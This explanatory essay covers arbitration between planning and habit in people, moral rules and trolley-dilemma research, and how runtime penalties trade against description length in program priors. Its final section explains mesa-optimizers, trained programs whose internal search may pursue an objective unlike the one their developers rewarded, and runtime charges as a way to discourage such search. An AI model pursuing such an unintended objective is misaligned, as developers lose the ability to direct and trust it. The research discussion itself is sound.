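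Habit and planning lead to different choices after a rare flight. Suppose a player takes ship A, lands on ship B's usual planet and finds treasure. Since choosing ship A led to a reward, a model-free learner becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner becomes more likely to choose ship B, because that ship usually goes to the planet with the treasure.

People do some of both, so researchers estimate a weight w between 0 and 1 for each player. They assume that the player values each ship at

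Q(ship) = w × Q(planned) + (1 − w) × Q(cached)

and find the w that best accounts for the whole series of choices. For example, suppose the best alien on ship A's usual planet pays out 40 per cent of the time and the best on ship B's planet pays out 70 per cent of the time. A planner values ship A at 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ship B at 0.61. If the cached values are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the combined value favours ship B only when w is above 0.625. A player who usually chooses ship B in such situations will get a high estimate of w.

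The weight describes how closely a player's choices resemble a planner's, but not how much computation the player did. A player could make a planner's choices without planning, by learning responses to particular combinations of ship, planet and treasure.

### When planning earns nothing extra

To test whether people weigh the benefits of planning, researchers need a task in which planning has benefits. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players of the original two-step task, varying the weight they gave to planning from 0 to 1, and found that players who planned more did not earn more. Akam and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion.

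Part of the reason is that choosing the right ship makes little difference. If the best aliens on the two planets pay out 60 and 50 per cent of the time, the better ship leads to treasure 57 per cent of the time and the worse one 53 per cent. The payout probabilities also stay close together and change slowly enough for a model-free learner to keep up. Having to choose between aliens makes the choice of ship less important. And since each visit produces either treasure or nothing, a player learns little from a single visit about how often an alien pays out.

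Kool and colleagues redesigned the game to remove all five problems. Each round starts with one of two pairs of ships. In each pair, one ship always goes to the red planet and the other to the purple one. Each planet has one alien, who gives or takes away points, and the amount changes quickly over a wide range. A planner who finds a good payoff on the red planet will go there next time from either pair of ships, whereas a model-free learner raises the value only of the ship it took. In simulations, the five changes together made the relationship between planning and earnings about 230 times stronger, although each had little effect alone.

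The researchers then recruited 406 people online, of whom 199 played the new game and 207 the original. Among the 197 players of the original game whose data they analysed, the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.10, which could easily have arisen by chance. Among 184 players of the new game, it was 0.55. The simulations support the explanation that planning raised earnings, but the correlation alone does not show this, because attentive players might both plan more and earn more.

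People also planned more in the new game than in the original. This fits the earnings theory, but the new game differed in other ways. For example, players could lose points, and that risk might have prompted them to think harder.

### Higher stakes

Kool, Gershman and Cushman tested their theory more directly by changing the stakes from round to round. Some rounds began with a cue that rewards would be five times larger. In the redesigned game, where planning earns more reward, the median weight on planning was 0.65 in low-stakes rounds and 0.87 in high-stakes rounds, a statistically reliable difference across 98 players. In the original game, the median rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the change was not reliable across 100 players. The analysis behind these figures, in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, also allowed for other effects of the stakes, such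 as less random choices.

Players of the original game did respond to the stakes cue, choosing the option with the higher estimated value more consistently when the stakes were high. The increase in planning was also significantly larger in the redesigned game than in the original. This is the best evidence that people consider what planning earns, and don't just think harder whenever more money is involved. The effect was modest, however, at about a third of a standard deviation.

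*Incentives boost model-based control across a range of severity* extended the finding to 839 people recruited online, with varying levels of psychiatric symptoms.

Theories based only on uncertainty or reliability do not predict this result, because larger rewards do not make either system's predictions more accurate. Keramati and colleagues' formula does not straightforwardly predict it either, because if every reward becomes five times larger, the value of information and the average reward rate both rise fivefold and the decision stays the same. One could adapt the formula by multiplying only the value of information in high-stakes rounds, but it would then also tend to predict more planning in the original game, because it assumes that planning always reveals an action's true value.

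People may also learn from experience when planning is useful. In *When models matter* (2026), some participants trained on a game whose starting position changed often, while others trained on one where it usually stayed the same. Repeating a rewarded action works well if the starting position stays the same, but a player whose starting position keeps changing needs to know where each action leads. In a later test, the participants who had trained with more changes planned more. They seem to have carried over what they had learned about the value of planning.

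Higher stakes do not help people overcome every automatic response. People tend to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a punishment, even if the task requires the opposite. These tendencies are called Pavlovian biases and are distinct from learned habits. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* found that people took longer to respond when more was at stake but showed the same biases, so a slower response is not proof of better control.

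### A second task and a harder plan

If planning needs limited mental resources, occupying those resources should reduce it. Otto and colleagues (2013) tested this by giving players of the original two-step task a second task in some rounds. Players had to remember two numbers that differed in value and printed size. After learning whether they had found treasure, they reported which side of the screen had shown the number with the larger value or the larger print. According to Kool and colleagues' review, model-free learning strongly influenced choices in these rounds, and planning had almost no influence. Psychologists have used the same method to study moral judgement.

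Interfering with brain activity can also reduce planning. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region near the front of the brain that supports deliberate control. Disrupting it on the right side made choices more model-free, but disrupting it on the left reduced planning only in people with low working memory capacity.

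Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, gave people practice on the two-step task first and found in two studies that a second task no longer reduced their planning. Practice may have made planning easier, or the players may have stored the responses a planner would choose. Either way, choices that look planned do not always require much effort, so a decision's flexibility alone does not show how much computation it required.

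In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) varied how many steps ahead players had to plan. In simple rounds, players chose one of three ships, each of which flew to a different planet. In complex rounds, they first chose between two space stations, each of which led to a different pair of ships, so the first choice required thinking two steps ahead. Players had two seconds for each choice. Among 98 players, the average weight on planning was 0.70 in simple rounds. In complex rounds, it was 0.50 for the first choice and 0.71 for the second, when only one step was left.

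The players might have been unable, rather than unwilling, to plan two steps ahead in the time they had. A second experiment therefore gave 102 players more training and up to ten seconds for each choice. It also included rounds in which one planet offered a diamond worth 200 points, compared with a usual maximum of nine. Players made the correct first choice in 92 per cent of the simple diamond rounds and 88 per cent of the complex ones. In ordinary rounds, the weight on planning still fell from 0.82 to 0.69. It also fell among the 54 players who had made no mistakes in the diamond rounds, so even players who could plan the longer route used planning less when only a few points were at stake.

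In a third experiment, Kool and colleagues made the wait for the reward equally long in both kinds of round and changed the payoffs so that planning earned nothing extra in either. The weight still fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This rules out two other explanations of the earlier results but raises a problem for the earnings theory. If planning takes effort and earns nothing extra, people should stop planning, but these players still planned a good deal. They may have needed longer to learn that planning earned nothing extra, or they may have expected it to, based on other tasks.

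Kim and colleagues found that people planned more as their task became more complex, unless the results of their actions were also very uncertain, in which case they relied more on model-free control. More steps make a plan harder to compute, which favours habit, but more options leave the agent with less experience of each one, which makes its cached values less accurate and favours planning. Daw and colleagues give this limited experience as the reason that rats with two levers and two foods keep planning.

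A 2016 study by Keramati and others, which Kool and colleagues cite, found that people planned less when they had less time. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the effect of complexity in the first experiment. People may have judged that planning was not worth the time, or they may have been unable to finish it.

### Are the apparent habits really habits?

Choices that look model-free in the two-step task may come from planning with a mistaken model. Suppose a player believes that some ships are lucky. After finding treasure with ship A, she takes ship A again, even if it reached the planet by a rare flight. She is predicting the results of her actions and choosing the action she expects to turn out best, but her choice counts in the analysis as evidence of model-free control.

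Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) showed that misunderstanding the task can produce this pattern, and found evidence that many players do misunderstand it. When they gave players more detailed instructions, most choices were model-based. Estimates of w from the original game may therefore exaggerate how much people rely on habit.

Players are less likely to make this mistake in the redesigned games, because each ship always flies to the same planet and players practise the routes beforehand. The diamond rounds also confirm that many players knew the routes. Players might still hold other false beliefs, such as that an alien pays better when a particular ship brings the player. But such a belief could explain the effect of the stakes only if it grew stronger in low-stakes rounds, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

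Another objection is that most of the evidence that practice turns plans into habits comes from animals, while the evidence on stakes and complexity comes mainly from people playing games online. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits in people in the laboratory and failed, which fits Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' result with students. This may be partly because experiments with people often involve two responses and two outcomes, and rats also keep planning under those conditions. A few days in a laboratory may also be too short to match the years people spend on everyday habits. But neither explanation is evidence that practice produces habits in people.

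Some researchers question the division into two systems. Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, another region deep in the brain, reflected planning as well as model-free predictions, though they had expected only the latter. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, warn that the two-system view can distort the questions researchers ask. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues doubt that model-free learning explains habit well, because a model-free learner still adjusts its actions based on past reward. A habit might instead grow stronger through repetition alone. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* derives both habitual and controlled responses from description length.

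These objections make it unclear what a low value of w measures. They matter less for the finding that people's choices depend more on consequences when this earns a larger reward, because that finding is about a change in behaviour, not the system that produces it.

### What the theories predict

The theories agree about the effects of long practice in a stable environment but disagree about stakes and time.

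| Change | Less uncertain estimate | Value of information against time | Reliability of predictions | Earnings minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long practice in a stable environment | Habit, unless the action is close to the reward or experience is spread thinly | Habit, unless the best options are about equally good | Habit, as its predictions improve | Habit, once planning earns little extra |
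| Sudden change in rewards | Planning | Planning, once the cached values become uncertain | Planning, if it predicts better | Planning, if it earns more |
| Time becomes more valuable | No direct effect | Habit | No direct effect | Habit, if the cost of planning rises |
| Higher stakes | No effect | No effect if all rewards grow equally | No effect | Planning, but only if it earns more |

On an ordinary evening, the commuter is likely to drive from habit because she has driven the route hundreds of times, the roads rarely change, and arriving five minutes late doesn't matter. If she has a flight to catch, the earnings theory predicts that she will consider other routes, provided they have saved her time before. If there is only one road to the airport, planning a route can't save her time, so she will drive it from habit however much she wants to catch the plane.

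## Are moral rules followed because they are cheap to apply?

The theories of arbitration don't explain why a person might keep a promise that no longer benefits anyone. In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed that moral rules draw on the habitual system. In their accounts, condemning an act regardless of its results resembles looking up a stored value for it, while weighing its results resembles planning. If they are right, following a moral rule could take little computation, because looking up a stored value takes little.

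### The trolley problem

Both proposals try to explain why people judge two versions of the trolley problem differently. In each version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Both actions trade one life for five, and most people would flip the switch, but about 90 per cent think it is wrong to push the man (Ayars, 2016, *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*). Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person for five "utilitarian" and the refusal "deontological", after the theories that judge acts by their results and by rules, respectively.

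Joshua Greene and colleagues had earlier attributed the refusal to an automatic emotional reaction and the utilitarian choice to controlled reasoning. Cushman objected that both choices involve feeling. A person who would push the man calculates that five is more than one, but also cares more about saving five. For Cushman, the choices differ in whether the person values the outcome or the action.

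In both the switch and push versions of the trolley problem, a model-based planner compares the number of deaths and favours acting. A model-free system chooses by the values stored for each action, without counting the five lives. Pushing people has a negative value because it has usually led to tears or a scolding, while flipping a switch has no such history. People can also learn these values by watching others, and can attach them to broad categories such as "harm a person". Cushman's theory needs these categories because people also condemn poisoning one person's drink to save five, although few have had bad experiences of putting something in a drink.

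Some evidence suggests that people attach value to actions themselves. Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to perform pretend harmful acts, such as pointing a fake gun at the experimenter or smacking a doll against a table. The volunteers' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, although they knew that nobody would be hurt. They reacted less when they only watched such acts, so imagining a real injury does not explain the response. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman later found that people with a stronger dislike of such acts, for example stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, were more likely to give deontological answers to moral dilemmas. Dislike of harmful outcomes, such as a footballer breaking a leg, did not predict their answers.

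### A third, reflexive system

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds the Pavlovian system, whose reflexes make people hold back when they expect something bad. She compares the footbridge and switch versions of the trolley problem with a third case, in which a switch opens a trapdoor that drops the man from the bridge into the trolley's path. People object most to pushing the man, less to using the trapdoor, and least to diverting the trolley.

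Pushing a man off a footbridge and flipping a switch to drop him through a trapdoor have the same outcome, and in both cases his body stops the trolley. But pushing people has led to worse results in the past than flipping switches, so pushing has a lower stored value. The physical contact may also bring to mind the man's screams, which would strengthen the reflex to hold back.

The trapdoor and the diverted trolley both involve flipping a switch, so Crockett needs another explanation for that difference. She draws on work by Huys and colleagues (2012) on how people prune decision trees. In their account, people stop following a branch when they reach a loss, even if a larger gain lies beyond it, whereas the commuter described earlier drops only routes that could not be the best. When the trolley is diverted, the man's death is a side effect, on a separate branch from the rescue, so a person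 can stop thinking about his death and still count the five lives saved. With the trapdoor, the rescue depends on the man's death, so a person who stops there never considers the rescue.

Suppose that saving five people is worth 5 points, killing one is worth −1, and pruning halves the weight of everything on a branch that contains a death. Diverting the trolley is then worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 points, and opening the trapdoor is worth (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. Pushing loses another 2 points for its history of bad outcomes and 1 for the stronger reflex against it, which leaves 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. In Crockett's account, the three systems' contributions sum to a value V, which determines the probability of acting. If doing nothing has value 0, that probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ⱽ).

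| Case | Planning, after pruning | Stored value of the action | Extra reflex | Total | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 99% |
| Open the trapdoor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Push the man | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 27% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the three systems could produce the order that researchers find. They also show that a judgement can look like rule-following when no rule is involved. In Crockett's explanation, a person who objects to the trapdoor is weighing outcomes but has stopped the search early, even though the person seems to be applying a rule against using people as a means.

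### Objections to the comparison

Ayars's first objection is that people find many actions aversive without thinking them wrong. She imagines Sam, who visits the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam may dread cafés from then on, but he won't think other people are wrong to visit them. The volunteers who smacked the doll presumably didn't think they were doing anything wrong either.

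She suggests that moral condemnation may require both recognizing that an act breaks a rule and feeling an aversion that makes the violation matter. This could also explain why people who dislike pretend violence tend to give deontological answers. They may care strongly about the rule against harm and therefore dislike anything that resembles breaking it.

If Ayars is right, a moral judgement takes more than looking up a stored value, which requires little computation. The person also has to apply an action filter, and a rule such as "never harm anyone intentionally" requires working out what someone intended. Crockett's account includes a similar preliminary computation, in which she proposes that the planning system turns the story into a set of actions and outcomes that the other two systems can then respond to.

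The second objection is that if stored values are learned from experience, people with different experiences of violence should judge the footbridge case differently. Boys use and see more physical force than girls, yet in a study of 8,778 people, men were only slightly more willing than women to accept the sacrifice in cases of this kind. People from different cultures and levels of education also give similar answers, and children as young as three condemn the push. People object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, even though that method is unusual.

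One reply is that a little experience may be enough, and nearly every child has that much. Crockett also points out that children do not have to learn from their own mistakes, because parents tell them not to hurt people and the planning system can train the stored values, as in the Dyna architecture. These replies make the theory more plausible but harder to test, because if they are right, people with very different lives will reach the same judgement.

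Ayars's third objection is that Cushman's theory does not explain why intention matters. People think it is worse to bomb civilians deliberately than to bomb an enemy knowing that civilians will die, although the physical act is the same. Cushman proposes that people store values for subgoals. "Harm a person" is a subgoal when you push the man but not when you divert the trolley, which requires only "divert a train". Ayars replies that someone who diverts the trolley still knowingly harms a person, so the proposal works only if one of two further claims is true.

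One explanation for the effect of intention is that the model-free system learns about intended results but ignores foreseen side effects. Cushman and Morris (2015) found that people can store a value for a goal such as "get to blue" in a game. But reaching blue was both the aim and the foreseen result, so the experiment could not separate the two. Another explanation is that intended harm has usually had worse consequences than foreseen harm. But the victim suffers either way, and a child who knowingly breaks things while reaching for something on a shelf will probably be told off too. Ayars acknowledges that this objection applies less to Crockett, who explains the effect by pruning.

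### Learning which actions harm others

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people rely more on model-free learning when their choices could hurt someone else. It adapted the two-step task so that the outcomes were painful electric shocks instead of treasure. The shocks were for the player in some blocks of trials and for a stranger in others. The researchers analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people.

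The average weight on planning was 0.55 when players were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. Players were more likely to switch after a choice that led to a shock for the stranger, even if a rare transition had caused the shock. A separate analysis found that model-free learning influenced choices more when players were protecting the stranger, but planning did not influence them less. The weight on planning can't distinguish stronger model-free learning from weaker planning, because it falls in either case.

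Lockwood and colleagues found no difference in reaction times, though players might have decided faster for the stranger if they were using stored values to save effort. Planning did not improve results in this version of the game, so players lost nothing by relying on model-free learning.

The players already knew that shocks were bad and had to learn which pictures led to them. They were therefore learning a cached policy for achieving an outcome, the prevention of pain, rather than a constraint on their actions. The experiment supports Cushman and Crockett's claim that model-free learning contributes to moral behaviour, but it does not show that moral rules are stored action values.

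Another version of the task separated the strategy from the kind of learning behind it. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, participants faced 125 trolley-type choices between following a moral rule, such as obeying authority, and weighing costs and benefits, for example to save a larger group. Each choice had some probability of leading to a good or a bad result. Participants used both model-based and model-free learning to decide which strategy to rely on. A person can therefore get into the habit of weighing consequences, or plan to follow a rule because it tends to turn out well. This undermines any simple match between rules and habit, or between weighing outcomes and planning.

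### Do distraction and time pressure favour rules?

If weighing outcomes takes more effort than following a rule, people who are distracted or hurried should give more deontological answers. Greene and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 82 people and footbridge-style dilemmas. According to Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time while a stream of digits ran underneath. In the distracting condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

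Distraction slowed the utilitarian answers but not the deontological ones, which suggests that the utilitarian answers took more mental work. But participants gave as many utilitarian answers as they did without distraction, so the extra work did not make them stop weighing outcomes and fall back on a rule.

Earlier evidence on speed has not held up well. In 2001, Greene and colleagues found that people were especially slow to approve of personal harms, such as pushing a man off a footbridge. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the effect came from a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5 per cent of participants approved of the harm. Without those dilemmas, the predicted pattern disappeared.

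In another experiment, people gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. If utilitarian answers come from correcting a first impulse, many people should start with a deontological answer and then switch to a utilitarian one. Only about 11 per cent of the pairs of answers followed this pattern, while about 74 per cent were utilitarian both times. So about seven in eight of the final utilitarian answers were the same as the immediate ones.

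Trémolière and Bonnefon varied how many lives a sacrifice would save. When it would save five people, participants approved of it less often while remembering a complicated pattern of dots than while remembering a simple one. When it would save 500, the harder memory task made no difference. Critics of the usual interpretation point out that the number of lives affected answers only when people were under heavy load or short of time. These people were still considering consequences, even with less capacity to think about them.

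Larger studies have found that time pressure and cognitive load have little effect on moral judgments. In the time-pressure experiment in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), 543 people had to answer quickly and 559 had to wait before answering. Those who answered quickly gave utilitarian answers to 48.6 per cent of the dilemmas, compared with 45.3 per cent for those who waited. Time pressure was predicted to make utilitarian answers less common, but the small difference was in the opposite direction and could have arisen by chance. A second experiment compared 143 people under cognitive load with 168 who were not, and again found no reliable difference.

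*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies tried to encourage or discourage careful thought through distraction, time limits, fatigue or stress, and instructions or exercises. On average, participants made slightly more utilitarian judgements in conditions that favoured thinking. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12) and narrowly missed statistical significance. This is roughly the difference between 50 and 52 per cent of people approving of a sacrifice.

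Even this small effect may be exaggerated, because small studies that contradicted the theory seem to have been less likely to be published. One correction for this reduced the estimate to −0.02. Another method gave −0.11, although it tends to overcorrect.

The average could hide a real effect if many of the manipulations failed to change how people thought. In studies where a check showed that the manipulation had worked, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant. It was just 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, where the theory predicts the clearest effect. Results also varied widely, even within single studies.

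Some researchers have tried to measure separately how strongly people respond to consequences and how strongly they respond to a rule against harm. They compare answers to the usual dilemmas with answers to dilemmas in which acting would cause more harm than it prevents, so that both considerations favour doing nothing. Rehren combined 12 such studies, with 2,577 participants. More thought increased the influence of consequences by 0.11 standard deviations, but this increase was also not statistically significant.

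More thought may also strengthen the influence of rules, as *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) reports. It also notes that time pressure has reduced utilitarian judgements in some studies, increased them in others and left them unchanged in still others.

Quinlan and Cohen question whether answers to these dilemmas reveal how people reasoned. Someone may refuse to push the man in front of the trolley because they doubt his body would stop it, which is a judgement about consequences. The dilemmas themselves add to this uncertainty. When five professional philosophers examined a set based on Greene's, they found that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

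People's answers to moral dilemmas may not match what they do. In one experiment that Quinlan and Cohen describe, participants had 20 seconds to redirect an electric shock from five mice to a single mouse. When they believed the choice was real, 16 per cent let the five mice receive the shock, compared with 34 per cent who said they would when they only read about the situation.

In the two-step task, by contrast, a second task almost eliminated the influence of planning. One likely reason for the difference is that trolley stories require little planning. The reader learns from the story which actions are available and how many people will die after each, and only has to compare two numbers. Following a rule cannot save much computation when the alternative is so easy. The studies therefore provide little evidence about problems in which a person has to think of the options and predict their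 results.

### Actions that do not come to mind

A rule could save more effort earlier, by limiting which actions a person considers. Phillips and Cushman (2017) investigated this in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* by asking people whether various events were possible. In a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017), they report that participants who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral events impossible. Time pressure had a similar but smaller effect on judgements about irrational events.

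The researchers found a similar effect when they replaced "possible" with "could", "might" or "may". Answers about whether someone had been forced to act also followed the quick judgements of possibility, not the considered ones. A person may therefore seem to have had no choice because the only alternatives were immoral.

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the main finding. The effect also depended on the immorality of the event, such as killing a person or torturing a child. They expected people to respond differently to events set in a war, where killing enemy combatants is permitted, but the wartime setting did not change responses as they had predicted. Quick judgements of possibility may therefore reflect what is usually wrong more than what a particular situation allows.

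*By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, a TheScienceBreaker article about the research, explains that people ignore immoral actions as a useful shortcut, because such actions are rarely good solutions. A traveller who has missed the last train might think of walking, phoning a friend or finding a hotel. She probably won't consider stealing a car, so she doesn't have to work out how to start one or whether the police would catch her.

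A moral rule aids planning when it keeps some options from coming to mind. A traveller who never thinks of stealing a car still compares outcomes, but she has fewer to compare, and the saving multiplies with each further step she looks ahead. This can also take less computation than an action filter, which would have to test the option of stealing a car before rejecting it.

Reflexive pruning saves computation later, after a person has thought of an action, because they stop following its consequences when they reach a loss. Both shortcuts can lead a person to miss the best plan. Crockett notes that people keep pruning this way even when it is counterproductive. A person may likewise overlook an action that is usually wrong but justified in an emergency.

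Trolley stories describe the forbidden action, such as pushing the man, so people can't use the first shortcut, which is not thinking of that action. This may help explain why time pressure affects judgements of what is possible but has little effect on judgements about trolley stories.

But the shortcut of not considering immoral actions is not specific to moral rules. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that people tend to consider actions that are likely and generally valuable. People leave out irrational actions for much the same reason as immoral ones. An agent that cares only about outcomes can save computation in the same way, as a commuter does by never considering the motorway at rush hour.

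With more time, people recognize that the immoral events are possible. According to the Harvard Gazette (2017), Cushman sees the restriction as practical because it lets people concentrate on options worth their time. But a person who follows a rule only because the alternatives do not come to mind might stop following it after more thought. To keep following it, the person has to reject an action they have considered, which requires a filter or a negative value for the action.

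### Where a rule comes from and what it costs

Cushman and Crockett's theories are partly about how people acquire moral rules, but a rule's origin does not determine how much computation it takes to apply. A child may learn from being scolded that it is wrong to hurt people on purpose, yet still have to think hard about whether a classmate meant to trip her. An adult who gives up meat after months of reading and reflection may later pass the butcher's without a thought, because the rule has become a cached response.

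The evidence from people gives little support to the idea that they follow moral rules because weighing consequences is too much work. When a story supplies the actions and their results, distraction and time pressure hardly change people's judgements. Moral rules could plausibly reduce the work more when people have to generate the options themselves, but the experiments on what people consider possible did not measure how much planning they avoided. A more direct test would give people a problem several steps long, with and without a moral rule that excludes some of the actions, and measure how many plans they consider and how long they take.

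## Can a charge for runtime outweigh a difference in description length?

A charge for runtime can outweigh a difference in description length, but it rarely does in the form that theorists have studied most. In noughts and crosses, the search program was shorter than the table of moves but slower to run. A learner that could end up with either one needs some way to convert between bits of description length and steps of runtime.

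Theorists usually express such preferences as a prior, which is the probability a learner gives each possible solution before it sees any data. A runtime charge is any penalty or limit on the computation a solution uses, whether in a prior or in training.

### Three kinds of charge

Ray Solomonoff's prior, from the 1960s, does not penalize runtime. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight, but two programs of the same length get the same weight even if one runs for a second and the other for a century. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out that a very short program is not much use if it takes a million years to give an answer.

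**A logarithmic charge** adds one bit for every doubling of the runtime. The best-known version is Levin complexity, written Kt. For a program of L bits that takes T steps, the cost is

L + log₂ T

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes the program search method that this rate of exchange comes from. In phase i, a computer runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of L bits 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps. An extra bit of length halves the steps a program gets in each phase, which delays it by one phase. Doubling the number of steps it needs has the same effect. A program of L bits that needs T steps therefore finishes in the first phase whose number is at least L + log₂ T.

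Schmidhuber's speed prior weights each program by the phase in which it finishes, which already depends on its length, and then by its length again. Filan and colleagues show that this weight is roughly 2⁻²ᴸ / T for a program of length L and runtime T, so the prior counts length twice and the logarithm of time once. They propose a variant with weight 2⁻ᴸ / T, which matches Levin's formula.

**A linear charge** adds a fixed number of bits, λ, for every step:

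L + λT

An electricity bill works like this, because the ten-thousandth step costs as much as the first.

**A hard limit** rejects every program that takes more than a set number of steps and makes no distinction among the rest.

### 400 bits against 600

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two programs handle a company's complaints equally well. The first searches for the best outcome, is 400 bits long and takes 10,000 steps per decision. The second proposes stored responses and checks them against a rule. It is 600 bits long, including the part that proposes responses, and takes 100 steps per decision.

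| Charge | Outcome search | Rule-governed program | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | Search |
| Logarithmic (Levin) | 413 | 607 | Search |
| Logarithmic, length counted twice (Schmidhuber) | 813 | 1,207 | Search |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 500 | 601 | Search |
| Linear, λ = 0.05 | 900 | 605 | Rule |
| Limit of 20,000 steps | 400 | 600 | Search |
| Limit of 1,000 steps | Not allowed | 600 | Rule |

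Under Levin's formula, taking 100 times as many steps adds only 6.6 bits to the search program's total, while its shorter description subtracts 200. Its total would be the larger of the two only if it took more than 10⁶² steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶.

Even exponential growth in the search adds little to this charge. With ten actions available at each step, looking one step further ahead adds only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If evaluating an end state takes one step of computation, a complete search would have to look 63 steps ahead before the rule-governed program had the lower total of description length and runtime charge.

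A logarithmic charge could still reverse the order if each doubling of runtime added more than one bit. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* treats Levin complexity as one point on a continuum where length and the logarithm of runtime can have any relative weight. In the example, the rule-governed program has the lower total once each doubling adds more than about 30 bits.

Filan and colleagues prove that, under the speed priors, programs whose runtime grows faster than the quickest program's contribute a vanishing share of the prediction as a sequence of data grows. This result doesn't separate the two complaints programs, because their runtimes grow at the same rate. Over n decisions they take 10,000n and 100n steps, so the ratio stays at 100 however large n becomes, and the search program keeps its lead.

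With a linear charge, the order reverses when λ exceeds the difference in length divided by the difference in runtime:

λ > (600 − 400) / (10,000 − 100) ≈ 0.02 bits per step

At that rate, 50 extra steps count about as much as one extra bit. By the same formula, a charge of 0.0002 bits per step would be enough if the search took a million steps instead of 10,000.

The limit of 1,000 steps rules out this search program, whatever its length, but not all search programs. One that searched to depth three instead of four might need only 1,000 steps and hardly any more bits. It would fail only if the shallower search made noticeably worse decisions.

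All these figures depend on the programming language and the machine. A built-in search command would shorten one program, and built-in tables might shorten the other. The choice of machine matters much more for a linear charge than for a logarithmic one. Filan and colleagues assume that their reference machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, which could mean squaring the number of steps. Going from 10,000 steps to 100 million would raise the search program's logarithmic charge from 13 bits to 27, but its linear charge, at 0.05 bits per step, would rise from 500 bits to 5 million.

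### A stored policy for the outcome

The comparison so far leaves out a cached policy that serves an outcome. If this policy takes 100 steps, like the rule-governed program, each of the three charges is the same for both, so the shorter one is preferred. Under any of the charges, the cached outcome policy would be preferred to the 600-bit rule-governed program if it took 550 bits, but not if it took 700.

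A runtime charge therefore favours stored answers over computed ones. It favours a constraint only if the constraint gives the shorter stored answer.

A rule may or may not add to a program's description length. A rule such as "send every complaint about an injury to the legal department" can replace hundreds of separate responses with one line. A rule against unauthorised refunds is more likely to add length. Suppose the rule-governed program has a 550-bit proposer and a 50-bit filter. The proposer alone would be shorter and slightly faster, so it would win if it did equally well in training. But if training penalizes unauthorised refunds, the proposer does worse without the filter, and a cached outcome policy also needs some bits to avoid them.

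The two programs could even end up identical, because an agent with an outcome objective may cache its refusal of unauthorised refunds. Any charge for length or runtime would then be the same for both.

### Time penalties and learned search

Alignment researchers became interested in runtime charges as a way to keep a trained network from searching for outcomes its developers did not intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of options for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimizer is a trained program that does this, for example through outcome search. Training produces both the search and its objective, so the objective can differ from the one the developers rewarded.

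Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers. A program that stores the route through a long maze has to list every turn, while a general pathfinding method may take fewer bits and also solves every other maze. They expected a penalty on time to have the opposite effect, because it would push the training process to work out useful heuristics in advance. This is the same trade-off as in the 400-bit example, and they presented it as a hypothesis and did not test it experimentally.

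Their paper also contains a simple model of when search is worth having, which suggests that a limit on runtime may reduce search without eliminating it. The model measures the work of selecting a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits of selection to spend on N situations, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation the program meets, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

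(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits of training and building a search takes 50 bits for every bit it contributes, so f(x) = 50x. If all the training goes into search, the search contributes 20 bits in each situation, whether there are 10 situations or 1,000. If all the training goes into stored responses, each response gets 100 bits when there are 10 situations but only one bit when there are 1,000.

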